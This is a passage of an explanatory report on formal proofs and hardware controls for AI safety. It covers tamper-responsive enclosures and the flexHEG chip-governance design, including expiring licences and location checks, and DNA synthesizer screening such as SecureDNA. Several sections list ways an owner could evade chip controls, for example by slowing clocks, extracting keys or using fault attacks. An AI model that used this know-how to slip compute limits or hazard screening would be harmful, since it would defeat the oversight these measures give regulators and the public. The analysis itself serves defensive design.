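The detection statement is mostly a claim about the world, though part of it can be mathematical. If the wires of a mesh are at most a tenth of a millimetre apart, a straight rod thicker than that cannot pass through without breaking or moving one. This covers only rods, not light, X-rays or an attacker who keeps the mesh's measured resistance unchanged, much as the technician kept the laser cutter's switches reading "closed". *Transporting a coprocessor*, a chapter of an IBM manual, mentions that the card has no X-ray sensor, though this doesn't mean that X-rays can extract a key. The designers had to decide which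 threats to detect, and no theorem about the alarm circuit can establish whether they left one out.

In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro accepts that any security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers. For the most important infrastructure, he would have that class include every agent that obeys the laws of physics. Tamper detection could then be proved, but only with a physical model of every way to reach the key. Until someone builds such a model, the evidence that detection works is that skilled people have attacked a device and failed. This is useful evidence about known methods but much weaker evidence about an AI that might invent new ones.

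### False alarms and sabotage

A device that erased its key every day, even without an attack, would satisfy both statements. The specification therefore also needs to forbid erasing the key without an alarm and to limit the rate of false alarms. Engineers can prove that a design meets the first requirement, but they have to measure the false alarm rate.

The second requirement is hard to meet in a large data centre. If each device has one false alarm in a thousand years, a site with 100,000 devices loses about two a week. Requiring two sensors to agree would reduce the losses, but an attacker who set off only one could then get in. For security, Petrie and Aarne suggest using many sensors, any of which can trigger the response alone, and they also list rare false alarms among their design goals.

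An attacker can also set off the alarm on purpose. Thales' *Tampering or Decommissioning the HSM* explains that pulling one of its security cards from its slot erases everything on the card. Some IBM cards have a jumper wire that owners can remove to destroy the secrets before sending a card for repair. These features are sensible when secrecy matters most and the owner has a backup, but a saboteur with a minute in the server room could use them to disable the machine. If a card has been proved to erase its secrets on every alarm, this sabotage is guaranteed to work. If many devices had the same temperature limit, a cooling failure might erase them all.

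A saboteur can sometimes disrupt hardware without physical access to it. Lin and colleagues explain that an Nvidia card reports itself as defective after nine uncorrectable errors in one bank of memory. A program that causes about one such error an hour could therefore get a working card taken out of service.

### The bet on an unpickable lock

A mechanical lock has few parts and a narrow job, so it is a good small test of whether formal proof can cover physical attacks. Among other projects, *Provably Safe AI* proposes a lock with a proof that nobody can pick it mechanically. In ordinary locks, the same parts sense the shape of the key and check whether it is right, and lock-pickers exploit this. Omohundro would separate the two functions so that nothing an attacker can reach from outside depends on the correct key, which is the mechanical counterpart of noninterference.

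The specification is harder to write than it looks. One commenter asked whether a key-shaped tool with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors would count as a pick. As with the electronic lock, the theorem must also either exclude attacks that try every key or limit the number of attempts, since someone with all 1,000 keys could try them in under three hours at ten seconds each.

Hatfield-Dodds called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that nobody would attempt it, or that the attempt would fail. A supporter of the programme accepted in 2024, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. They agreed on these terms:

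- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless there is a formally verified design, a proof that it resists mechanical picking, and at least three consistent physical copies.
- The proof must cover at least 1,000 different keys, and lock-pickers must be able to study the design in advance.
- If the locks exist, the supporter wins at the end of 2027 provided that credible experts have tried to pick one and failed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if anyone succeeds.
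- If it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or no credible expert tries to pick one, both give half their stake to charity.
- The team behind LessWrong, the forum that hosted the discussion, settles any dispute.

At these odds, ignoring the charity outcome, the supporter breaks even with a 1 in 11 (about 9%) chance of winning. The supporter later put the chance below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months, but did not concede, since AI might still speed up the work. In July 2026 the discussion still showed no lock or settlement. Hatfield-Dodds will win the $1,000 unless someone produces the proof and the three locks by 31 December.

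The lack of a formally verified lock would be weak evidence that one is impossible, because apparently nobody has tried to make one. It would be better evidence about the programme's pace. AI agents learned to verify kernels and processors over the same two years, but verifying a lock requires a formal model of springs, pins and friction, and so far neither the model nor the lock has appeared.

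## Enforceable limits on AI chips in data centres

The most ambitious plan to put proved digital logic inside a tamper-responsive enclosure is for the chips that train AI models. Developers of the most powerful models need many thousands of these chips and very few companies make them, so rules built into the chips could apply to most of the largest AI projects. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG. It would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a *guarantee processor*, a small auxiliary processor that checks or enforces rules about how people use the chip. The main aim is to let rival states check each other's AI projects without seeing each other's secrets.

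### What the hardware should guarantee

People want five main guarantees from AI hardware. Each can hold exactly as written and still fail to cover something those people care about.

| Guarantee | How a chip could provide it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| It runs only approved code | It starts only programs that an approver has signed | Harmful use of an approved program |
| It expires | It needs a new licence every few days or months | Work done before the licence runs out |
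| It stays in one place | It must answer a trusted computer nearby quickly enough | Users who rent it from another country |
| It stops on command | An authority refuses to renew its licence | Copies of a model already on other hardware |
| It reports training compute truthfully | The guarantee processor counts operations and signs the total | Several separately trained models combined into one system |

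Petrie and colleagues argue that an expiring licence is the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely. The owner controls every cable into the machine and can block a stop command, and the chip cannot distinguish a blocked command from one that was never sent. With an expiring licence, an owner who blocks messages also blocks the renewals, so the chip stops when its licence runs out.

### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

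The guarantee processor would be open source, so outsiders could study the design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. It would also be small enough for the proof methods that already work on cores like Ibex. Engineers could prove that it starts only signed firmware, blocks forbidden operations, and does not leak its keys through timing. Nvidia's GPUs provide some precedent. They reportedly contain 10 to 40 small RISC-V cores for jobs such as chip management, and Petrie and Aarne say the security logic on these cores appears to have a formal proof.

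Such proofs take the guarantee processor's inputs as given. The processor could monitor the AI chip by reading its memory, instructions, network traffic or power use, but an attacker might falsify any of these. Petrie and Aarne favour an *interlock*, a component through which all data entering or leaving the AI chip must pass. Engineers could then prove that no data leaves the chip without the guarantee processor's approval, assuming the chip has no other outside connection.

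The interlock could also encrypt the data so that only approved chips can read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that, for Nvidia's H100, encryption would take the equivalent of about 0.5% of the chip's computing power for traffic to the wider network, about 3% for the fast links between GPUs, and 11% for all traffic to and from memory.

The guarantee processor would redo a random sample of the chip's calculations, because watching the traffic does not show whether the chip did the calculation its owner declared. Petrie and Aarne suggest making the processor about as powerful as one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. If it rechecks one result in 192, and the owner cannot predict which, it has a 0.5% chance of catching a single false result and a 95% chance of catching at least one of 574 false results. An owner who needs to falsify only a few results would probably not be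 caught.

The enclosure has to stop people from bypassing these controls, and how strong it must be depends on the guarantee. If the chip only reports on past use, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough. If the chip has to follow a rule in future, the enclosure must be tamper-responsive, disabling the chip before an attacker gets control.

Designers also have to decide how much to enclose. An enclosure around a single chip would probably force an attacker to use specialised tools such as a focused ion beam. An enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to introduce. However, breaking into it would expose every chip inside, and staff could not open it to replace a broken part. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that a sealed rack can keep working after a few failures.

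### Counting operations

A guarantee processor can sign claims about what its chip has done. Petrie and Aarne work out in detail one such claim, about how many arithmetic operations went into a model. Counting these operations is hard because the chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, and a simple running total counts some of the work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its own result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds this total to its 2,000, it gets 5,000, but the two chips have done only 3,000.

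To solve this, each guarantee processor keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip. It sends the log with each result, and the receiver keeps the larger of the two logs' numbers for each chip. A's log then has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the right total. For a million chips, the log would take about 30 megabytes.

We can prove that this method never undercounts. The invariant is that each chip's log includes every operation that could have influenced the data on that chip. This is true at the start, when the memories are empty. A new calculation raises the chip's own entry, and an incoming result comes with its own log. Merging the logs by taking the larger number never lowers an entry, so the invariant holds after every step.

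This scheme could fail if a chip sends its log first and keeps calculating while it transmits the result, because the later part of the result may then depend on operations that the log leaves out. Petrie and Aarne would therefore add an allowance for those operations to the log in advance and halt the transmission if the chip exceeds it.

The proof assumes that each chip counts its own operations correctly and that the memories were empty. It also doesn't cover work done elsewhere, so a developer could partly train a model on other chips and bring it in disguised as training data. To prevent this, auditors could inspect incoming data, or the interlock could block any data less than a few months old. If each run may use at most 10^26 operations and outside data must be at least three months old, a developer who wants to reach 10^27 needs ten runs and more than two years of waiting.

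### Proving where a chip is

To check a chip's location, a trusted computer at a known place (a "landmark") sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Because the signal has to travel both ways, an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds came from at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away but cannot make it seem nearer. In practice, the method usually identifies only the country, according to Petrie and colleagues.

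The bound applies to the signing key, which need not be in the chip. An owner who extracted the key, as researchers did with Intel's attestation keys, could ship the chip to another continent and leave a cheap computer with the key near the landmark to respond in its place.

### Changing the rules and fitting old machines

The rules will need to change as AI does, and whoever can approve new firmware controls the chip. Petrie and Aarne propose that an update should need valid signatures from at least *k* of *n* named parties, for example three of five governments. Their sketch of the check goes through the signatures one at a time, skips any from a party that is unauthorised or already counted, and accepts the update when the count reaches *k*.

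It is easy to prove that this program never accepts an update with fewer than *k* approvers. The invariant is that the list of counted parties contains only authorised parties with valid signatures, each listed once. If the programmer forgot to skip repeats, a government that submitted its signature three times would be counted three times, and the proof would fail at the step showing that each party is listed once.

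But the sketch does not check version numbers, so it would also accept an old release that the governments signed years ago, even if attackers have since discovered a flaw in it. The theorem would still be true, because the old release does have three approvers. Petrie and Aarne list protection against such rollbacks as a separate requirement for the guarantee processor.

The original plan for flexHEG came from David Dalrymple, a co-author of both the 2025 design and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It included permanent limits on future rules, so that no update could ever make chips report to an authority. These limits resemble the meta-contracts that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed. Petrie and colleagues think such limits are probably infeasible for early versions, because someone would have to define "backdoor" and "reporting to an authority" in a formal language, and nobody could later correct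 the firmware that enforced those definitions.

The most secure way to get a guarantee processor into a data centre is to build it into the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne expect this to take 1 to 4 years for all leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years.

A faster way is to replace the network card, which already sits between the AI chips and the wider network. If this goes smoothly, data centres could have the new cards within two to four years. A proof about the card would cover only the traffic that passes through it, so someone would still have to rule out other connections and stop the owner from removing the card.

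New firmware or software would be faster still. Firmware would need the manufacturer's help and would depend on a signature check at startup that attackers can sometimes disrupt. Software in a trusted execution environment can sign a record of what it ran but cannot stop the owner from running something else.

### A licence that runs out

Suppose a chip has a counter *c* and works only while *c* is above zero. Each clock cycle subtracts one from *c* until it reaches zero. When a token arrives with a valid signature from the licensing authority, the chip sets *c* to *N*. The specification is that the chip stops within *N* cycles if it receives no new tokens.

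The invariant is that *t* cycles after the last token, the counter *c* is at most *N* − *t*, or zero once *t* reaches *N*. It holds at *t* = 0, when *c* is *N*. If it holds after *t* cycles and *c* is above zero, the next cycle subtracts one, which leaves *c* at most *N* − (*t* + 1). If *c* is zero, it stays at zero. By induction the invariant holds after every cycle, so after *N* cycles *c* is zero and the chip has stopped.

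At 1 gigahertz, seven days is 604,800 × 10^9 cycles, so *N* is about 6.05 × 10^14. The largest number that fits in 49 bits is about 5.63 × 10^14, so the counter needs 50 bits. The proof is the same length for any *N*.

The proof also shows why the counter has to stay at zero. If a 50-bit counter subtracts one from zero, it wraps round to 2^50 − 1. A chip with this fault would pause for a single cycle and then run for another 13 days. The inductive step would fail at *c* = 0 and reveal the mistake.

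A chip that never ran would meet this specification, so the designer should also require that the chip never stops if valid tokens arrive fewer than *N* cycles apart. The design meets this requirement because the counter restarts from *N* after each token and cannot reach zero before the next one arrives.

Neither theorem rules out the owner using the same token every six days. To prevent this, the chip could generate a random number, accept only a token that includes that number, and then generate a new number. Engineers can add this to the model and prove that each token works only once, provided that the random numbers never repeat. They also have to assume that the counter and the random number survive a power cut. If the counter went back to *N* whenever the machine restarted, the owner could restart it every week instead of getting a new token.

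The model also leaves out fault attacks that make a comparison give the wrong result. The chip checks at every cycle whether *c* is above zero, so one wrong result there gives the attacker only one extra cycle. One wrong result in the signature check gives seven days, and flipping the highest bit of an expired counter gives six and a half. A designer with limited space for duplicate circuits should therefore protect the signature check and the stored counter first.

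The counter measures clock cycles, so a seven-day licence lasts 70 days if the owner slows the whole chip to 100 megahertz. The chip does no more work in total, so this is acceptable if the aim is to limit computation, but not if the chip has to stop within a week of the authority's decision. If the counter has its own clock, an attacker could slow only that clock to a hundredth of its speed and get 700 days of work at full speed. The counter and the computing circuits should therefore share a clock, or the chip should have a protected clock that keeps real time.

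Petrie and Aarne point out another loophole in counting cycles: the owner can secretly leave a chip idle to save up its running time. With single-use tokens, the most an owner can save is a full counter and one unused token, or 14 days. If each licence lasted three months, the limit would be six months. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring reports on how much the owner uses each chip. Shorter licences would also help, but they burden operators more, especially those who keep their machines off the internet.

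### If someone learns to forge signatures

Licences, updates and signed claims all depend on digital signatures, which rest on unproved assumptions about how hard certain mathematical problems are. The proof that the chip stops within *N* cycles of accepting the last licence token the authority issued must therefore also assume that nobody can forge a token.

This hypothesis became more doubtful in December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on 5 December that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, so proving the software correct would not remove them. The companies named no algorithm and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They also said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's *post-quantum* standards,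 which are meant to resist quantum computers and use different mathematics. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) explains that the US government's warnings were not entirely consistent. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said there was no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The companies' statement leaves open whether the weaknesses affect elliptic-curve signatures, which are common in secure hardware. A chip designer therefore cannot tell from public information which of the older schemes are still safe.

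Forging the licensing authority's signature would do more damage than most physical attacks. A forger could license every chip that trusts the authority's key, while someone who breaks into an enclosure gets only the chips inside it. Replacing the signature scheme later is also risky, because the chip would use the old scheme to check the update, and a forger could install a different update first. If the old scheme is stored in permanent memory, nobody can replace it.

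Petrie and Aarne recommended quantum-resistant signatures in April 2025, partly because AI might speed up progress in quantum computing. A cautious designer could require two signatures on every token, one from an older scheme and one from a post-quantum scheme, so that a forger would have to break both. This would make it easier to believe that tokens cannot be forged, but it would not prove it. The main evidence for the post-quantum schemes is that skilled people have tried and failed to break them, and people can now use AI to try.

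### Who controls the off switch

Nvidia opposes built-in off switches. In a blog post in August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that an off switch would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip from the 1990s with built-in access for the government, in which researchers found security flaws.

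Expiring licences can limit chips without a backdoor, but if the licensing authority goes offline for longer than a licence lasts, every chip that depends on it stops. Sharing the authority among several signers helps, within limits. If a licence needs three of five signatures, a thief has to steal three keys to forge a licence, and the chips stop only if three signers fail or refuse to sign. Requiring four signatures makes forgery harder, but it also lets any two signers stop every chip. Petrie and colleagues would also keep the circuit that responds to tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

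A government could also abuse the power to refuse licences, for example to punish a company or put pressure on another country. Petrie and colleagues accept that a global scheme would have "significant potential for abuse". They suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule, or building the chips to verify claims but not enforce rules. As a middle option, owners could bind their own chips to a rule for a fixed period. Agreeing to renew early would give others some warning if an owner planned to stop complying.

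Another safeguard is a *baseline ruleset*, a set of uses that remain available after a licence expires. When its counter reached zero, the chip in the example might slow down instead of stopping, keep working in small clusters, or run previously approved models. The authority must not be able to take the baseline away, so it cannot force owners to install a fix if someone finds a loophole. It is also hard to decide how much the baseline should allow, because allowing more protects owners better but leaves the authority with less to enforce.

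Surveillance is also a worry, because the guarantee processor can see everything its AI chip does. Proponents reply that the processor can do its checks locally and sign only the conclusion, such as "this model used fewer than 10^26 operations". To check its location, a chip could contact the landmark anonymously, time the response itself and report only that it is in a permitted area. This is a good answer for an ideal device, but Petrie and colleagues concede that early versions would need physical inspections, and inspectors need a register of who owns the chips and where they are.

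The scheme also does not cover chips that lack a guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues expect it to govern only the projects that use the most computing power, and would rely on inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies for the rest. This is reasonable while dangerous models need very large clusters, but less so if developers learn to train equally capable models on the older chips already in circulation. A country that makes its own chips could also leave the scheme by producing chips without the processor.

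### Prototypes and American law

By April 2025, engineers had built a flexHEG prototype that took detailed measurements of a chip's power use. The companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security were working on signed records of how a developer trained a model. Another prototype used existing confidential computing to test a model without showing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. All of these projects measure or report, but none enforces a limit. Petrie and Aarne estimated that an independent project could produce a working version of flexHEG for $10 million to $100 million. They recommended starting with a tamper-evident enclosure, which is easier to build than one that disables the chip.

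American legislation has focused on a narrower problem, the smuggling of AI chips to China. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would have made the government require location verification on exported advanced chips within 180 days. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* on wtfvote.us.

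*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which requires a "chip security mechanism" that makes it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The text does not require a diverted chip to stop working. The mechanism need not be electronic, since periodic audits at the buyer's site would count, and the Commerce Department decides which options to accept. Exporters would have to report any evidence of tampering. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, objects that inspections should be random, because a smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming can prepare for them. This criticism is fair and applies equally to inspections of tamper-evident enclosures.

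In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the electronic tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

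By 9 December 2026 the House had included the Chip Security Act in its final version of the annual defence bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. The bill also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months.

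If the final law keeps the committee's timetable, exported chips will need some kind of security mechanism by December 2027. The Commerce Department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to decide whether to require them, so its decision might not come until the end of 2030.

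## Which DNA a benchtop synthesizer should be allowed to print

DNA synthesizers are another of Tegmark and Omohundro's main examples. Before anyone can prove that a synthesizer refuses dangerous orders, someone has to define which orders are dangerous. That is harder than specifying a chip's licence counter, because everyone agrees on what a clock cycle is.

### Printing DNA in the laboratory

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides and written as A, C, G and T. A laboratory that needs a particular sequence usually orders it online, and the supplier can check the sequence and the customer before shipping. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, estimate that members of an industry consortium voluntarily screen about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis. They note that the price of synthesis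 has fallen more than a thousandfold since 2002, when it was over $10 per base pair (a nucleotide and its partner on the opposite strand).

A benchtop synthesizer does the same job in the customer's own laboratory. The user enters a sequence, and the machine builds it one nucleotide at a time. By April 2026 at least nine companies offered such machines. One of them, DNA Script, makes the SYNTAX, which uses enzymes to produce single-stranded DNA. SelectScience's *DNA Script expands on-demand DNA synthesis in India* reports on an agreement to distribute the machine there. A machine that stands on the floor can also count as "benchtop", according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from ASPR, an agency of the US health department, if its maker sells it for researchers to use themselves or in a shared facility at their institution.

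Researchers with a benchtop synthesizer get their DNA sooner, and no outside company sees their designs, which may be trade secrets. But this also means that no supplier checks what they print.

Most benchtop synthesizers print short strands, up to about 200 nucleotides, because errors add up. If each nucleotide attaches correctly 99.5% of the time, about 37% of strands are perfect after 200 steps, but only 0.7% are after 1,000, and many genes are longer than that. It would be easy to prove that a machine never prints more than 200 nucleotides in one strand. But the proof would not show what people can make with the machine, since laboratories routinely join short strands into genes.

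### Three possible rules

Let *s* be the sequence that a user asks for. People who talk about a "safe" synthesizer may have any of three rules in mind:

- **Harm rule:** if the machine prints *s*, the probability that anyone comes to harm through *s* is at most ε. "Prints nothing harmful" is the case where ε is zero.
- **Blocklist rule:** if the machine prints *s*, no run of *w* consecutive nucleotides in *s* is on a hazard list *H*.
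- **Allowlist rule:** if the machine prints *s*, then *s* is on an approved list, or the job comes with a valid signature from a named authority on exactly that sequence.

As with the licence counter, each rule also needs a companion requirement, here that the machine print every job the rule permits.

The blocklist and allowlist rules apply to strings of letters, so a computer can decide whether an order complies. Suppose *w* is 4 and someone orders GATTACA. The order contains four runs, or *windows*, of four letters: GATT, ATTA, TTAC and TACA. If TTAC is on the blocklist, the machine refuses the order. In general, a sequence of *n* nucleotides has *n* − *w* + 1 windows.

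A program can check these windows one after another, keeping a count *i* of those that have passed. The invariant is that none of the first *i* windows is on the list. It holds when *i* is 0. At each step the program either finds a match and refuses the order, or finds none and adds 1 to *i*. If printing can begin only when *i* reaches *n* − *w* + 1, the machine obeys the blocklist rule for every order. The proof is the same for any list, including an empty one.

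The allowlist rule is even simpler, and its proof, like the previous one, involves no biology. The machine looks up the order or checks a signature, much as an AI chip would check a licence token. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signature.

No such program exists for the harm rule, because harm depends on what someone does with the DNA, how living cells respond and who is exposed, as well as on the letters.

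| Rule | What people have to supply | What a proof would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | A definition of harm, and a model of biology and of the user | The risk from each printed sequence stays below a limit | Nobody has such a model |
| Blocklist | A hazard list and a definition of a match | No printed sequence matches the list | Hazards that nobody has listed |
| Allowlist | A list of approved sequences, or an authority's public key | Every printed sequence has approval | Delays to new research, and mistaken approvals |

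### Which rule did the proponents mean?

Dickson's second objection, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), is about the harm rule. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would require simulating the virus and an entire human body over several years. For comparison, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of a single cell's life in 2022, using a "minimal" cell of two billion atoms to keep the problem manageable.

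A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Simulating them all for two years would take about 2 × 10^18 times as much work as simulating the Illinois cell for 20 minutes, even if human cells were equally simple. Hatfield-Dodds made the same complaint in a talk, saying that a proof of this kind requires "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

David Manheim, a risk researcher, replied under Dickson's post that Dickson was arguing against a claim nobody had made. Manheim agreed that such a simulation is essentially impossible, but said the proposal was to check narrower questions. As evidence, Manheim quoted one of the proponents' own examples, "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", which is a blocklist rule.

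In response to Hatfield-Dodds's talk, Omohundro said that he and his co-authors had assumed an allowlist of sequences, drawn up by a biosafety board for example, and had never proposed a system that would work out which sequences are safe for people. He said they wanted to stop a rogue AI from printing anything not on the list, by putting a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the synthesizer to check each sequence.

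Manheim is right about the example, but not about the whole literature. Dickson was responding to a passage in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that uses the harm rule. It proposes proofs that, for a given machine and any specific sequence, the "risk of harmful applications remains below a conservatively specified bound". The proponents had therefore described all three rules in different places, and some of the disagreement arose because critics and defenders had different rules in mind.

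The harm rule only sets a bound, so it does not quite require the simulation that Dickson describes, because a verifier could refuse every sequence it cannot show to be safe. But with present knowledge it could approve little beyond sequences with a long record of harmless use, so in practice it would enforce an allowlist.

Dickson's objection does not apply to the other two rules, because comparing strings of letters requires no model of the human body. The questions of who writes the lists and how good they are remain open.

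### New research and unknown hazards

An allowlist works well for a laboratory that prints the same few sequences every day, such as one that makes a fixed set of diagnostic tests. A board could review each sequence once, and the machine would then refuse everything else, including hazards that nobody has discovered.

Research is different, because biologists often want DNA nobody has made before. A gene of 1,000 nucleotides has 3,000 versions with one nucleotide changed and about 4.5 million with two, since each nucleotide can change to any of three others. A board could approve all these versions at once, but it would then have to judge millions of sequences nobody has tested, which brings back the harm rule on a smaller scale.

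An authority could instead sign each order as it arrives. Baum and colleagues tested their screening system on more than 150,000 sequences ordered by customers. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. The authority would therefore have to automate most of its decisions, and the obvious automatic test is to compare each order with a blocklist of known hazards. The allowlist could then admit hazards that are missing from the blocklist.

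A blocklist lets most new research through without delay, but it can contain only hazards that someone has recognised or predicted. New hazards keep emerging in nature, and AI can now help people design proteins that function like a known hazard but have a different sequence. Curators can respond by adding predicted variants, and the evidence on this is fairly encouraging. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) reports a test of four recently updated screening programs on AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins. Two robustly detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz still calls for new approaches because the design tools are also improving.

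The window length *w* must also be short enough to fit within the shortest fragment being screened, but a very short window matches harmless DNA by chance. There are about a million different sequences of 10 nucleotides, so a list of a million windows of that length would flag most orders. There are about 1.2 × 10^18 sequences of 30 nucleotides, so a million-entry list of those would produce a chance match roughly once in every trillion random windows. Real DNA isn't random, however, and related organisms share many genes, so curators still have to remove entries that also occur in harmless organisms.

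Publishing a hazard list would also tell malicious people what to make. Keeping it secret conflicts with the hope that anyone could audit a provably safe machine. A buyer could check a proof that the synthesizer enforces the list, but could not read the list to judge whether it is adequate. For that, buyers would have to rely on trusted experts who test the screening with sample orders.

### How SecureDNA checks an order

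Kevin Esvelt, whose research Hatfield-Dodds did not want a specification to block, is one of the designers of SecureDNA, a free screening system that keeps both the hazard list and the customer's order private. Baum and colleagues describe how it handles an order:

1. Software at the synthesizer splits the order into overlapping windows. It also works out which protein fragments the DNA could encode, and treats those in the same way.
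2. The software disguises each window with a random number and sends the result to a group of *keyservers*.
3. The keyservers transform the disguised window using a secret key and send it back. The software removes the random number, which leaves a keyed fingerprint of the window.
4. The software sends the fingerprints to a database, which holds fingerprints of the hazards made with the same key. The database looks for exact matches.
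5. The database answers "accepted", "alert" or "denied". It also sends a signed, timestamped receipt stating how many windows it checked and against which version of the list.

A company that sells DNA can treat the answer as advice, but for benchtop machines it is final.

An ordinary hash would not provide enough privacy. It is hard to reverse directly, but a thousand computers each trying a billion windows a second could go through every sequence of 30 nucleotides in about two weeks. Anyone who held the hashes could then recover the order or the hazard list. A secret key prevents this, provided neither the synthesizer nor the database knows the key and the keyservers limit how many windows they process.

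Cryptographers call step 3 *oblivious* because the keyservers apply the key without learning what they have applied it to. For example, suppose a window corresponds to the number 3, the secret key is 4, and all arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. The fingerprint should be 12, the remainder of 3^4 = 81.

The synthesizer picks a random number, say 5, and calculates 3^5 = 243. It divides this by 23 and sends the remainder, 13. The keyserver raises 13 to the power of its key and gets 18, again keeping only the remainder. To cancel the 5, the synthesizer raises 18 to the power 9, because in this system raising a number to the power 5 and then to the power 9 returns the original. The result is 12, the correct fingerprint. The keyserver has seen only 13, which any of the ten possible windows could have produced with a suitable random number. The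 synthesizer has the fingerprint but not the key, and a real system uses numbers so large that nobody can work out the key from the fingerprints.

A single keyserver would attract attackers, and synthesis everywhere would stop if it failed. The designers therefore split the key among several servers. In their example, any three of five can do the calculation together, like the signers of a chip licence. To steal the key, a thief would have to break into three servers before they next change their shares, perhaps two weeks later.

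SecureDNA screens orders of 30 base pairs or more. In a trial covering 67 million base pairs from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China, it denied 0.41% of genes. All of these were closely related to a listed hazard, so none was a random false alarm. The screening was also fast and cheap enough for a benchtop machine to do its share on a $50 computer. Because very few ordinary orders are dangerous, a trial on them mainly measures how often the system stops harmless work, and provides much less evidence about how often it would miss a dangerous order.

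Some laboratories have good reasons to work with sequences on the hazard list. A biosafety officer can give them a signed exemption to present with the order. The machine may therefore print a sequence if it doesn't match the list or if an authority has approved an exception.

The receipt lets a supplier show later that it followed good practice, which may protect it from liability, but it does not record what the machine printed afterwards. Baum and colleagues assume that the synthesizer's owner wants to avoid making hazards, and acknowledge that software cannot make a machine take part unless its hardware is locked.

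### The first formal analysis of its protocols

SecureDNA's designers had rigorous proofs for the abstract cryptography, but not for the messages the working system exchanges. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues carried out the first formal analysis of those messages in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025), and presented it at the NDSS security conference in February 2026.

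They began by working out the protocols from the source code of version 1.0.8 and the recorded network traffic of a copy they ran themselves, because the written descriptions were not detailed enough. They then modelled three protocols: one for the machines to identify themselves to each other, one for ordinary orders, and one for orders with an exemption. They also had to write precise security goals, because the designers had stated theirs only informally.

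They used the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer (CPSA), a program that finds every essentially different way a protocol can run. In its model, the attacker controls the network and can read, block, alter and replay messages, but cannot break the encryption. If a security goal holds in all the runs CPSA finds, it holds in the model.

The identification protocol failed this test. It was supposed to verify the identity of both sides, but it verified only the keyservers and the database, not the synthesizer contacting them. This undermined the limits on how many queries each synthesizer may make, which are meant to stop anyone from reconstructing the hazard list by querying enormous numbers of sequences. An attacker who controlled a server that an honest synthesizer contacted could pose as that synthesizer and exceed its limit. Sherman and colleagues confirmed this with a working demonstration.

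They compare the flaw to a famous one in the Needham–Schroeder protocol, which was published in 1978. Nobody noticed that flaw for 17 years, until Gavin Lowe found it with an analysis tool. In both cases the encryption was sound, but the messages didn't establish enough about their senders.

The analysis also found that the database's responses were not securely linked to the queries. This could have let an attacker swap one response for another if a synthesizer reconnected in a particular way. The software did not allow such reconnections, so the attack would be possible only if a future version did.

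SecureDNA's developers replied that they rely partly on monitoring the system and responding to suspicious behaviour, using code that the analysts had not seen. They also said that keeping the list secret is not very important, except for the few newly discovered hazards, because public documents already describe most known ones. Sherman and colleagues were not persuaded, since the project's own documentation had called for the highest level of secrecy compatible with usability, and a much simpler design would do if secrecy didn't matter.

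Monitoring may well catch this kind of abuse, but outsiders cannot judge the monitoring without seeing how it works. In any case, the developers fixed the identification protocol in version 1.1.0 by replacing it with one that Sherman and colleagues had proposed and checked with CPSA.

The flaw threatened the secrecy of the list more than the accuracy of the screening. The analysis did not examine whether the list contains the right hazards, and such methods do not detect programming errors.

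### Rules in the United States, Britain and the European Union

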